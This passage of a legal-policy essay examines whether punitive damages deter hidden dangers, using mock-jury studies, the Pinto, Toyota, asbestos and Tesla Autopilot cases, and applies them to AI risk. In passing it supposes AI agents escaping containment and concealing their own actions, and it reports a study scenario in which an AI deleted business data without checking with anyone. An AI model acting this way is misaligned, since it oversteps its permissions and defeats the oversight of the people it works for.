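Jurors judge a risk after something has gone wrong, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. Reid Hastie and Viscusi asked one group whether a railroad would be reckless to keep running trains over a stretch of track that federal safety officials had found dangerous. They gave another group the same facts but added that an accident had happened there. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that jurors show a strong hindsight bias and judges a weaker one, and that judges should therefore set punitive damages.

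In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert (1999) argues that the design could not establish any of this. He also points out that hindsight is often right. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, people had better reason to think that launching it in cold weather was dangerous. MacCoun adds that at least two other studies found hindsight bias in professional judges, and that groups are somewhat less prone to it than individuals.

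Whatever its size, hindsight bias would favour plaintiffs in cases about harm that happened. After a near miss, it could favour the developer instead, because jurors in a suit over an escaped model would know that no power station had failed and might conclude that none was ever likely to. Jurors also have trouble with risks that, like catastrophic AI risk, are very unlikely but could cause great loss. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found, in another experiment with almost 500 people, that errors in applying negligence rules were particularly large for such risks.

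### Blame when a machine does the harm

None of these experiments involved a product that acts on its own. Studies disagree about whether people judge machines more or less harshly than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two on automated driving. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and a car shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the car less. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. In experiments on hiring, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged by sex discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, and less likely to hold the company liable. But Rutgers Law School describes surveys by Camilla Hrdy and other researchers in which people seemed more willing to find a company liable, and to award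 more, if it had used AI rather than employees to obtain a competitor's valuable information.

One possible explanation for several of these results is that people get angrier at a company when they can see a human choice behind the harm, such as a decision to go after a rival's secrets, than when a machine seems to have gone wrong by itself.

When people can't blame an AI system, they can shift its share of the fault to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed it. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide fault in cases of accidental harm among the victim, the user, the company and the system. Thirty-six percent gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. Participants were then told that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and were asked to divide the fault again. If the company answers for its system, it should absorb the system's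 share. But in 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of that share went to the victim or the user. Much of this came from people scaling up everyone's share in proportion, but in 27 percent of the answers the victim or user took more than a proportional increase would have given them.

One participant judged a case about a leaked manuscript as follows.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
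|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company absorbed the system's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the loss was $1 million and each defendant paid only its own share, the company would owe $300,000 instead of $550,000. If a court capped punitive damages at nine times that sum, the cap would fall from $4.95 million to $2.7 million.

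In the case closest to an agent acting outside its limits, an AI system deleted a business's data, and 37 percent of answers blamed the AI. One participant gave the system 65 percent of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company behind it separately. The study did not ask about punitive damages, and a plaintiff's lawyer would emphasize to jurors that people chose to release the system. Still, jurors may be least inclined to blame an AI system's maker for the failures in which the system acts most independently.

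In chatbot cases, the company is easier to blame. DOAR (2026), a consultancy that advises trial lawyers, surveyed 1,010 jury-eligible people about suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Two thirds said the company should bear responsibility when its chatbot played a part. People who used AI regularly were less likely to say so, which suggests this anger may weaken as more jurors use AI. DOAR did not ask about other kinds of AI failure, so the survey cannot show whether chatbot deaths anger people more than an escaped agent would.

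### Exxon's money and other doubts

In 1994 an Alaska jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. While appealing, the company paid for research on how juries set such awards, including the Phoenix experiment, the experiment on outrage and the railroad study. Multinational Monitor (1999), a magazine critical of large corporations, reported that Exxon had also funded Viscusi in 1998. Exxon cited some of the research in its appeal. Lempert vouches for Hastie's integrity but worries that a company with billions at stake can distort the overall picture by choosing what to fund, even if every study is sound. When the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in 2008, it declined to rely on the mock-jury research because Exxon had helped pay for it.

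However, the finding that people do not set penalties by their consequences does not depend on research Exxon funded. Baron and Ritov reported it a year before the Alaska verdict, and Exxon did not fund the survey of Chicago law students. The claims that juries are erratic and that judges do better deserve more suspicion, because they were the ones that could help Exxon in court.

Most of the experiments also questioned people one at a time, whereas real jurors argue with one another. Lempert expected discussion to produce compromises and perhaps correct some biases. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested this in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, with more than 500 mock juries and over 3,000 people, again with Exxon's support. Discussion made large awards much larger and small ones smaller, which made juries less predictable. Lempert notes that discussion could still reduce hindsight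 bias, which is a separate problem.

Real punitive awards look more orderly than the experimental ones because they tend to follow the size of the compensation. That makes juries more predictable, but it doesn't help with hidden danger, since a near miss brings little compensation on which to base an award. MacCoun's caution applies to all of this work. Such experiments can show that a tendency exists, but they are a poor guide to its strength in a real trial, where jurors spend weeks on the evidence and a judge can reduce what they award.

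### Anger at concealment

Anger might still be a useful guide to danger if jurors are angriest at companies that knew of a hazard and hid it. Some verdicts fit this description. According to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*, a New Mexico jury in a 2026 case against Meta saw internal documents and employee warnings that the company had disregarded. A California jury saw similar evidence and awarded punitive damages. In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi recounts a $250 million punitive award against Chrysler over the death of a six-year-old thrown from a minivan. The family's lawyers argued that Chrysler had calculated that concealing a faulty door latch and fighting the lawsuits would be cheaper than admitting the problem and fixing it.

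The same executives often decide what to do about visible and hidden hazards, so a company that buries warnings about one may well bury warnings about the other. A developer's managers could learn from a large award for ignoring reports of distressed teenagers that burying any safety report is expensive. This is the best argument for trusting jurors' anger, and none of the experiments contradicts it directly. Schkade and colleagues suspected that stealth would increase outrage but did not test it.

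But the argument covers only danger that a company knows about and hides. A failure can be hard to detect even if the company hides nothing, for instance when an agent conceals its own actions. A developer can also publish a model's hazards and release it anyway, and its candour may calm a jury without making anyone safer. Concealment is also not the only thing that angers jurors. The carmaker in Viscusi's experiments paid more when it had weighed the risk, although his accounts of those cases do not mention it hiding anything. The smallest awards were against the company that had never studied the risk and the one that could show its studies had done good. A jury that treats those two alike gives a developer little reason to look for hazards it does not yet know about.

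### Blame as the point of punishment

Lempert writes that punitive damages exist to punish immoral conduct, whether intentional or reckless, and rejects the idea that they should be judged mainly by how well they manage risk. He sees deterrence as a welcome effect, but thinks compensation should already deter most wrongs that are likely to come to light. On this retributive view, the right failures to punish are the most blameworthy ones, so a juror who ignores the chance of detection has made no mistake.

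In *Outrage heuristic*, Sunstein looks back on his work with Kahneman and agrees that most people are "intuitive retributivists". He warns that a criminal justice system built on those intuitions will make serious and systematic errors if its purpose is to produce good consequences.

Retribution does not inherently favour punishing visible failures over hidden dangers. An executive who knowingly releases an agent that could black out a region, to beat a competitor by a month, is arguably more blameworthy than one who was slow to improve a chatbot's replies to distressed users, even if the blackout never happens. A consistent retributivist would want to punish the first executive severely. The mock jurors were less consistent, because their awards also depended on how badly the plaintiff was hurt, which is partly luck. But even consistent retribution gives no grounds for punishing anyone over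 a hazard that nobody could have known about, since nobody is to blame for it.

Lempert thinks even a retributivist must give risk some weight. If punitive awards badly distorted how companies handle risk, he writes, the justice they bring might not be worth the distortion. One such distortion would be a developer moving its best engineers away from containing AI agents because juries were angry about something else.

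## What punitive awards against manufacturers punished and changed

American juries have made manufacturers pay punitive damages since the first such product case in 1852, according to Mabry. Unlike most of the mock jurors, these jurors heard real evidence and deliberated before deciding. Their verdicts help show whether punishment outside the laboratory depends on how great the danger was, and the companies' later conduct gives some evidence of whether punishment deters.

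### Rare awards, often for insults

Most figures on punitive damages come from the Civil Justice Survey of State Courts, a series of federal studies of trials in the country's most populous counties. According to results collected by the Center for Justice & Democracy, a consumer group that opposes limits on lawsuits, juries awarded punitive damages to between 4 and 6 percent of winning plaintiffs in 1992, 1996, 2001 and 2005. In product cases in 2005, including asbestos cases, the share was 1 percent. Sharkey's figure for 1996 was 12.8 percent, but it excluded asbestos and breast implant cases, and there are so few product trials that the share can vary widely.

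Most awards are also small. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Punitive Damage Awards in Large Counties, 2001* (2005) lists 356 trials that ended in punitive damages. The median in tort cases was $25,000, and only nine awards reached $10 million. *Judges, Juries, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Hannaford and colleagues, 2006) found that awards had not grown since 1992 and that judges and juries set similar ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. *Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform* (Hersch and Viscusi) interpreted the 1996 survey differently and concluded that juries award punitive damages more often than judges do, and in larger amounts. It also found 63 punitive awards of $100 million or more. Juries made 95 percent of them, and the size of the awards did not correlate significantly with compensatory damages.

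The Institute for Legal Reform (2024), an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, found that only about a quarter of "nuclear verdicts", those of $10 million or more, included punitive damages. A developer that fears a huge verdict therefore has to worry mainly about compensatory damages, which depend on how badly someone was hurt.

The cases with high ratios of punitive damages to compensation mostly have little to do with dangerous products. In the 2001 survey, punitive damages were more than four times compensation in 17 trials over intentional wrongs, ten over slander or libel and seven over car accidents. *The Frequency, Predictability, and Proportionality of Jury Awards of Punitive Damages* (Vidmar and Holman, 2010) describes an earlier study of Florida verdicts from 1989 to 1998. The median ratio was 0.67 across all cases, 2.3 in cases of discrimination or harassment, and 6.3 in cases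 against funeral homes that had mistreated the dead. Mistreating a body endangers hardly anyone, but it would understandably anger a jury. In another Florida case, a jury awarded only compensation against a company but added modest punitive damages against its drunk delivery driver, whose fault was much easier to see.

### Whether companies can predict the awards

A company can respond only to a penalty it can foresee. Eisenberg, Goerdt and colleagues (1997), in *The Predictability of Punitive Damages*, argued from almost 3,000 trials that punitive awards follow compensation fairly closely. The legal philosopher David Luban was impressed, and Luban (1998), in *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, quoted their result as a formula:

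punitive damages = 8.117 × compensation^0.782

Because the exponent is below 1, the formula predicts a lower ratio as the plaintiff's loss grows.

| Compensation | Predicted punitive damages | Punitive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,800 | 1.8 |
| $100,000 | $66,000 | 0.66 |
| $1 million | $400,000 | 0.40 |
| $10 million | $2.4 million | 0.24 |

Under the multiplier rule, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages should depend on how likely the company was to escape liability, not on the size of the loss. If AI verdicts followed the formula, developers would receive the least extra punishment per dollar of harm in the cases with the worst injuries.

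In the *Exxon Valdez* case, decided under maritime law in 2008, the U.S. Supreme Court worried more about the exceptions and called the unpredictability of awards the real problem. It cited survey data in which the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages had a median of 0.62 but a mean of 2.90 and a standard deviation of 13.81. It cut the punitive damages from $2.5 billion to about $500 million. Eisenberg, Heise and Wells, whose data the Court had used, replied in *Variability in Punitive Damages* (2010) that most of the spread came from cases with very little compensation. Vidmar and Holman report that the average ratio was about 100 where compensation was under $1,000, but only about 1.5 where it was over $10,000. Juries are evidently willing to award far more than a small loss, but a hundred times $1,000 is $100,000, which a frontier developer would hardly notice.

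Viscusi (1998), in *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages*, raised the more serious objection that the formula applies only after a jury has set the compensation and decided to punish. When a company designs a product, it doesn't know what the compensation will be or whether a jury will punish it. The 1997 model explained just 12 percent of the variation in whether juries awarded punitive damages at all. It explained 46 to 47 percent of the variation in their size, but on a logarithmic scale, where a $1 million award counts as only twice a $1,000 one. Viscusi added that companies could not use the model to learn which of their safety decisions would lead to punishment.

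He was right about that, and it is the information an AI developer would need most. Knowing how often juries punish in product cases does not help an engineer choose between improving a chatbot's replies and containing an agent. Managers can still learn from their lawyers and from earlier verdicts against rivals. They can probably guess that hiding a known hazard is riskier than disclosing it, even if they have no statistical model to estimate how much riskier.

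### What companies did after losing

Michael Rustad, a law professor at Suffolk University, counted 355 punitive awards in American product cases from 1965 to 1990, about 14 a year. Judges later cut or overturned more than half of them. Leesfield's *Manufacturer Responsibility*, published by a law firm that represents injured people, reports his finding that 190 of 252 defendants outside the asbestos industry took some safety step after the litigation. They strengthened warnings, withdrew products or added safety features. *Punitive Damages in Products Liability Revisited (1991-2024)* (Rustad, 2025) examines later cases.

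Three quarters of the companies changed something, which is the best evidence that awards affect products. It does not show that the awards caused the changes, because a hazard bad enough to bring punitive damages often also attracts regulators, reporters and other plaintiffs. The changes also varied in value. A new warning label costs little and may prevent few injuries, while withdrawing a product ends both its danger and its benefits. The companies were also fixing products that had already led to punitive awards, so it is unclear whether they looked for other hazards.

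### Whether states with punitive damages are safer

If the threat of punitive damages makes companies more careful, states without that threat should have more accidents. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, tested this by comparing four states he classed as having no punitive damages (Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington) with the rest of the country. He chose mainly local risks, such as chemical spills and surgical mishaps, because he reasoned that companies would adjust these to each state's law.

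| Measure | Four states without punitive damages | Other states and Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, 1988–92 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Facilities reporting cuts in toxic discharges | 36% | 36% |
| Fall in total toxic releases, 1988–92 | 32% | 35% |
| Deaths from medical mishaps per 100,000 people | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| All accidental deaths per 100,000 people | 31.0 | 35.1 |
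| Product liability premiums per person | $7.63 | $8.26 |

The four states did about as well as the others, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. In one of the exceptions, discharges into rivers and lakes, the states without punitive damages had improved significantly more. The overall result held when Viscusi allowed for differences such as income and industry. He also separated states where companies could insure against punitive damages from states where they could not, since uninsured companies might take more care, and again found no consistent pattern. He concluded that juries' awards were too erratic to deter, and that states should abolish punitive damages against companies in environmental and safety cases. Exxon paid for part of this work, as it had for the research on jurors.

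Theodore Eisenberg, a Cornell law professor who did much of the survey research, objected that the comparison lacked the statistical power to detect a realistic effect. Viscusi's own figures support him. Among states that allowed punitive damages, the rate of chemical accidents was 10.8 per 100,000 people in those that banned insurance against punitive damages and 19.4 in those whose insurance rules were unsettled. Other differences between states must have caused most of that gap, and they could easily hide a 5 percent fall in accidents. There is little reason to expect a much larger fall. If one winning plaintiff in 20 receives punitive damages, and they average 1.5 times compensation, they add only about 7.5 percent to the damages companies pay at trial. Settlements made under the threat of punitive damages would add more, but surveys of trials can't measure them.

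Viscusi accepted that no test can prove an effect is zero, but he pointed out that neither of his critics had offered evidence that punitive damages deter.

Luban thought the comparison was flawed for another reason, which was that a company that sells in every state may take the same precautions everywhere, so the risk of facing juries in Texas also protects customers in Michigan. Viscusi replied that he had left out nationally marketed products such as cars for this reason, and that companies do respond to local law. For instance, differences between states in workers' compensation have large effects on job safety, and factories' water pollution responds to how strictly local officials enforce the rules.

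This is a good defence of the study as a test of chemical plants and hospitals. It also means the study provides little evidence about frontier AI models, which developers usually offer in every state at once. Rustad's evidence is more relevant to such products, because a carmaker that strengthens a part after losing in one state will normally strengthen it in every car it builds. A comparison between states would miss that improvement.

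Some of the measures in the chemical data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories report their releases of toxic substances. In *Potter v. Firestone*, people living near a California landfill used these reports and other government data to sue the company over their fear of cancer. The state's highest court allowed such claims under certain conditions, including that the fear came from the plaintiffs' own knowledge of the risk. The law requiring these reports had helped people sue over a hidden danger, and the new incident-reporting laws for AI might do the same.

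The two sides also disagreed about which cases punitive damages bring to court. Luban saw them as a bounty for lawyers and a check on companies that bargain ruthlessly. Viscusi answered that the bounty mostly goes to plaintiffs whose compensation is already large, and that the law could provide extra payment for legal fees if small cases need help. That extra payment would be more useful to the firm with a $20,000 bill for cleaning up after an escaped model.

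Later research has not resolved the dispute. *The Determinants of State-Level Caps on Punitive Damages* (Miceli and Stone, 2010) cites a 2007 study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that found fewer accidental deaths where states demanded stronger evidence for punitive damages. One possible reason is that fear of lawsuits keeps useful products and doctors out of a state. But states that tighten one rule often change others at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate. *The Punitive Damages Calculus* (McMichael and Viscusi, 2017) found that caps reduce the size of awards without changing how often courts make them, while a lower standard of proof increases both. These findings do not show how companies respond.

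Averages across industries may also hide differences between them. *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998) argues that the effects should differ substantially between industries and products. In the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, Viscusi describes product liability's record as mixed and warns that courts are worse at judging novel products than familiar ones. If courts are biased against novel risks, liability could discourage a safer product because its dangers are unfamiliar. It could also discourage a new way of containing AI agents if the first company to try it had to defend the method's remaining flaws to a jury.

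### The Ford Pinto

Such statistics do not measure whether juries punished the worst dangers. The histories of three kinds of product give more detail, beginning with the most famous punitive verdict against a carmaker.

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at around 30 miles an hour. Petrol entered the passenger compartment and caught fire. The driver, Lily Gray, died a few days later, according to the appeal court's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, lost parts of several fingers and of his left ear and needed years of skin grafts. In 1978 a jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that sum.

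The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision could push it onto exposed bolts. In Ford's own tests, prototypes leaked when hit at 21 miles an hour. The court heard that a package of changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected the tank in a crash like Grimshaw's. Making those changes to the 1.5 million cars that Ford later recalled would have cost about $23 million. The jury's award was more than five times that sum, but the judge's was less than a sixth of it. A company that expected only one award the size of the judge's would have saved money by not making the changes, although Ford faced many other Pinto suits.

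The law professor Gary Schwartz examined the Pinto's safety record in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). In the mid-1970s, roughly 300 people died each year for every million Pintos on the road. That rate was close to those of two American rivals, the Chevrolet Vega and the AMC Gremlin, and lower than the Volkswagen Beetle's. The Pinto had a somewhat worse record than comparable cars for fires after rear-end collisions, but those fires were rare. Federal regulators knew of 27 deaths from them by 1977, about four a year, when several hundred people a year were dying in Pintos from all causes.

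Schwartz's comparison shows that the danger at issue in the verdict caused only a small share of deaths in small cars, but this does not mean the jury was wrong. A rare danger can still be worth removing if the remedy is cheap. Regulators in the early 1970s valued a life at $200,000, which puts the loss from 27 deaths at $5.4 million, far less than the $23 million remedy. If a life is instead valued at today's figure of about $10 million, adjusted back to the prices of the time, the loss exceeds the cost of the remedy, even without counting survivors with severe burns. Whether Ford's choice was indefensible therefore depends partly on the value one puts on a life.

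Many people remember the case for a cost-benefit analysis, and MacCoun recalls the controversy over the revelation that Ford had used one to reject an $11 safety change. Schwartz found that the famous document, which Ford had prepared for the regulator, actually estimated the cost of preventing fuel leaks in rollovers for all American cars and light trucks. The story that Ford traded its own customers' lives for $11 has persisted despite this correction, roughly as one would expect from Viscusi's experiments with carmakers.

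It is unclear how much the verdict changed. The jury decided in February 1978, and Ford announced its recall that June. But a magazine exposé had appeared the previous summer, and federal regulators had made an initial finding in May that the tanks were defective. Since the 1977 model year, new Pintos had also had to meet a federal standard for rear collisions. The verdict may have hastened the recall, but Ford already had few alternatives left. Garber (1998) lists other pressures on carmakers, including buyers who can see seat belts and air bags for themselves and regulators who publish crash tests. Few Pinto buyers could have judged the position of a fuel tank, so they depended heavily on someone else to find the problem.

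Ford's tests gave the plaintiffs some of their strongest evidence. Taylor (1993) worried that the risk of test results being used in court discourages safety research, and proposed a legal privilege that would let companies facing punitive claims withhold those results from plaintiffs. The privilege might encourage more testing, but in Ford's case it would have hidden much of the evidence that made the company's conduct look reckless.

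### Sudden acceleration

In the mid-1980s, owners of the Audi 5000 reported that the car surged forward on its own while they pressed the brake. In November 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* interviewed a mother whose car had killed her six-year-old son. It also showed an Audi accelerating by itself because an expert had tampered with the transmission. Audi's American sales fell from about 74,000 in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991, which probably hurt the company more than any court judgment did.

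The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, concluded in a 1989 study that most of these drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. A fault in the Audi's idle control could cause a small surge that startled drivers, and the position of the pedals may have added to the confusion. Audi had already begun fitting a lock that kept the car in park until the driver pressed the brake. The lock prevented much of the danger without anyone having to settle what caused it, and it later became standard on American cars.

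The Toyota scare was more serious. In August 2009 an off-duty police officer and three members of his family died near San Diego when a floor mat of the wrong size trapped the accelerator of their borrowed Lexus. Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats and sticking pedals. Many drivers blamed the electronic throttle instead, and NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine it. In 2011 the engineers reported that they had found no electronic fault that could explain dangerous acceleration at high speed, but cautioned that this did not prove that none existed. NHTSA also reviewed crash recorders and found that many of the drivers had not braked at all.

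An Oklahoma jury disagreed in *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013). Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped off a highway exit and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Her lawyers offered the car's long skid mark as evidence that she had tried to stop. Michael Barr, a software expert who had spent many months examining Toyota's source code, testified that corrupting a single bit of memory could shut down the task controlling the throttle and leave the throttle open. He said the same failure could disable some of the protections meant to catch it. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, which allowed the jury to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled before the jury could set an amount.

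Barr's work is good evidence that Toyota's code was poorly designed and that this kind of failure was possible. Engineers produced it in test cars by deliberately shutting down the task. But a corrupted bit disappears when the car is switched off, so nobody could show that one had caused the Oklahoma crash. Toyota has always denied that its software was to blame, and NHTSA has not withdrawn its finding. The jurors had to infer the cause of the crash from the quality of the code, as a jury would if an AI agent did harm and left incomplete records.

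Owners' complaints to NHTSA alleged 89 deaths between 2000 and 2010, most of them unconfirmed, while about 400,000 people died on American roads. Pedal mistakes in all makes of car are probably a much larger problem. NHTSA estimated in 2015 that they caused about 16,000 crashes a year, but drivers who know they pressed the wrong pedal rarely think of suing the manufacturer, so juries never heard most of these cases. Better pedal design and automatic braking might save more lives than a perfect throttle program.

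Toyota's largest single penalty was for deceiving the public. In 2014 it agreed to pay the federal government $1.2 billion, 400 times the compensation in *Bookout*, and admitted misleading customers and regulators about the floor mats and sticking pedals. Nobody disputed that these mechanical faults existed, and prosecutors did not need to prove anything about the software.

### Asbestos

Asbestos did far more harm than either car, and its makers knew much about that harm. By 1930, British researchers had shown that the dust scarred workers' lungs. In 1935 the president of the American manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." The following year, asbestos companies began paying for animal research at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they controlled publication.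 When mice developed tumours, the companies had the references to cancer removed before the results were published.

Asbestos has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. The diseases usually took decades to develop, and sick workers had often handled several companies' products. American use of asbestos peaked in 1973, the year a federal appeals court upheld manufacturers' liability to an insulation worker in *Borel v. Fibreboard*. Lawyers uncovered the 1935 letters later in the 1970s, and juries began awarding punitive damages on a significant scale in the early 1980s. Johns-Manville, by then called Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with some 16,500 suits pending. By 2002 about 730,000 people had made claims, according to the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and more than 70 companies had gone bankrupt.

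The delay removed most of the deterrent. Suppose a company in 1935 foresaw a $100 million bill in 45 years and discounted future costs at 5 percent a year. It would have treated that bill as $11 million. For the company to treat it as $100 million, a court would have had to add punitive damages of eight times compensation. That is nearly the full single-digit ratio that the U.S. Supreme Court now allows, which leaves little room to adjust for victims who never sued. The executives who made the decision would also have retired long before anyone paid.

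Late punishment could also hurt other victims. The companies did not have enough money for everyone they had harmed, so a punitive award to one dying worker could leave less for the next. The federal judge who supervised tens of thousands of asbestos cases set the punitive claims aside so that more of the companies' assets would go to compensation. The trust that took over Manville's liabilities has paid most claimants only a small part of what their claims were worth. A developer that caused slow harm on this scale could also run short of money, and the people who fell ill last would have the most to lose from large awards to those who sued first.

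Tobacco litigation shows that punishment for slow, concealed harm can work better when the company is still rich. After the *Williams* ruling, Oregon's courts reaffirmed the $79.5 million award against Philip Morris. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the company's last appeal in 2009, as Vidmar and Holman note, and let the award stand. By then, decades had passed since the smoker took up cigarettes.

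Asbestos also shows the danger in Taylor's proposal. Companies had paid for the safety testing at Saranac, and a broad privilege could have kept the research from plaintiffs for longer. A narrower rule might protect only companies that promptly gave their results to a regulator. Companies could then test without creating evidence for future plaintiffs to use, but they could not use the privilege to hide their findings from the regulator.

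### What the three histories have in common

Punitive damages did not track the number of deaths. Pinto fires had killed 27 people that regulators knew of when a jury awarded $125 million over one crash. Asbestos was killing thousands of people a year by then, but its makers had not yet faced punitive damages on a large scale. The difference was mainly timing and proof. A car fire injures people immediately and the car's maker is easy to identify, while asbestos disease appears decades after exposure and may involve products from a dozen companies.

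Ford's crash tests, Toyota's source code and the asbestos executives' letters were all internal evidence that persuaded people a company had known of a danger or cared too little about it. This supports the view that juries punish concealment and indifference. The asbestos cases show that they can do so even when the harm was once well hidden. But each case began with someone's injury or death, and a near miss may leave nobody with an injury or death to sue over.

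These three cases are among the best known in American product law because they became scandals, so they cannot show how many serious hazards went unpunished. Two involve carmakers, which already answered to a federal regulator, and in all three cases the companies faced several pressures at once. Rustad's 252 defendants are a broader group, but it includes only companies that lost a punitive verdict.

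A fairer test would start with hazards instead of verdicts. Researchers could rank every defect that led to a federal recall over some period by the deaths and injuries it was likely to cause, then check which defects brought punitive damages. The ranking would still leave out defects that nobody found.

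## AI cases so far: driver assistance and chatbots

The fullest test so far of punitive damages for an AI failure is a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Families and state governments have also filed dozens of suits against chatbot makers, but as of early December 2026 no jury appears to have awarded punitive damages in any of them.

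### The crash in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane country road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot adjusts the car's speed to traffic and steers to keep it in its lane. It had limited the car to 45 miles an hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down to find it.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car's sensors detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car sounded no alarm and its emergency brakes never engaged. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Tesla and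 the plaintiffs disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the emergency braking by pressing the accelerator.

McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up, but he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. He testified, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

Tesla logged McGee's misuse of Autopilot but did not significantly restrict his use of it. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. He had already received one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash. Each strikeout was a small near miss that Tesla could have acted on, but none gave anyone grounds to sue.

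### The claims and the verdict

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and settled separately with McGee. The case against Tesla went to trial only on strict liability. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features:

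- geofencing, which would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The Chamber replies that none of these features was standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that everyone knows a driver must watch the road. The geofencing claim is the hardest to answer this way, because Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them turn it on elsewhere.

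The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. The plaintiffs' losses came to $129 million, and Tesla owed only its share, $42.57 million. About $19.5 million went to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to the trade publication Insurance Journal. The jury awarded the $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. If it expected a defeat to cost about $243 million, refusing made financial sense only if it thought its chance of losing was below one in four. That estimate was plausible, because Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023 and many other suits had ended in dismissals or settlements.

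Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

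### Which loss to compare the award with

Whether the $200 million punitive award exceeds Florida's usual cap of three times compensation depends on which compensation figure the court uses. Tesla's share is $42.57 million, which gives a ratio of 4.7 and a cap of $127.71 million, so the award would be about $72 million too high. Bloom used the plaintiffs' whole loss of $129 million, which gives a ratio of about 1.6 and a cap of $387 million, well above the award.

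Tesla's supporters seem to have the better legal argument here. They rely on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2023), in which a jury found losses of $300,000, put half the fault on the tobacco company and awarded $16 million in punitive damages. Florida's Supreme Court compared the $16 million with the company's $150,000 share. The Chamber adds that under Bloom's approach, a defendant 1 percent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could owe $3 million in punitive damages.

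The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm that campaigns for free enterprise, argues in its own brief for Tesla that at a hearing the plaintiffs gave up any claim to Florida's higher cap for known dangers. Tesla also claims that the plaintiffs agreed to the three-times cap before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Both briefs argue that the Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensation here, because the compensation is already substantial.

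The table shows what Tesla would pay in each case if the finding of liability survives.

| Result of the appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total | Ratio to Tesla's share | Ratio to the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $200 million | $242.6 million | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million | 3 | 1.0 |
| One-to-one limit | $42.6 million | $85.1 million | 1 | 0.3 |
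| No punitive damages | Nothing | $42.6 million | 0 | 0 |

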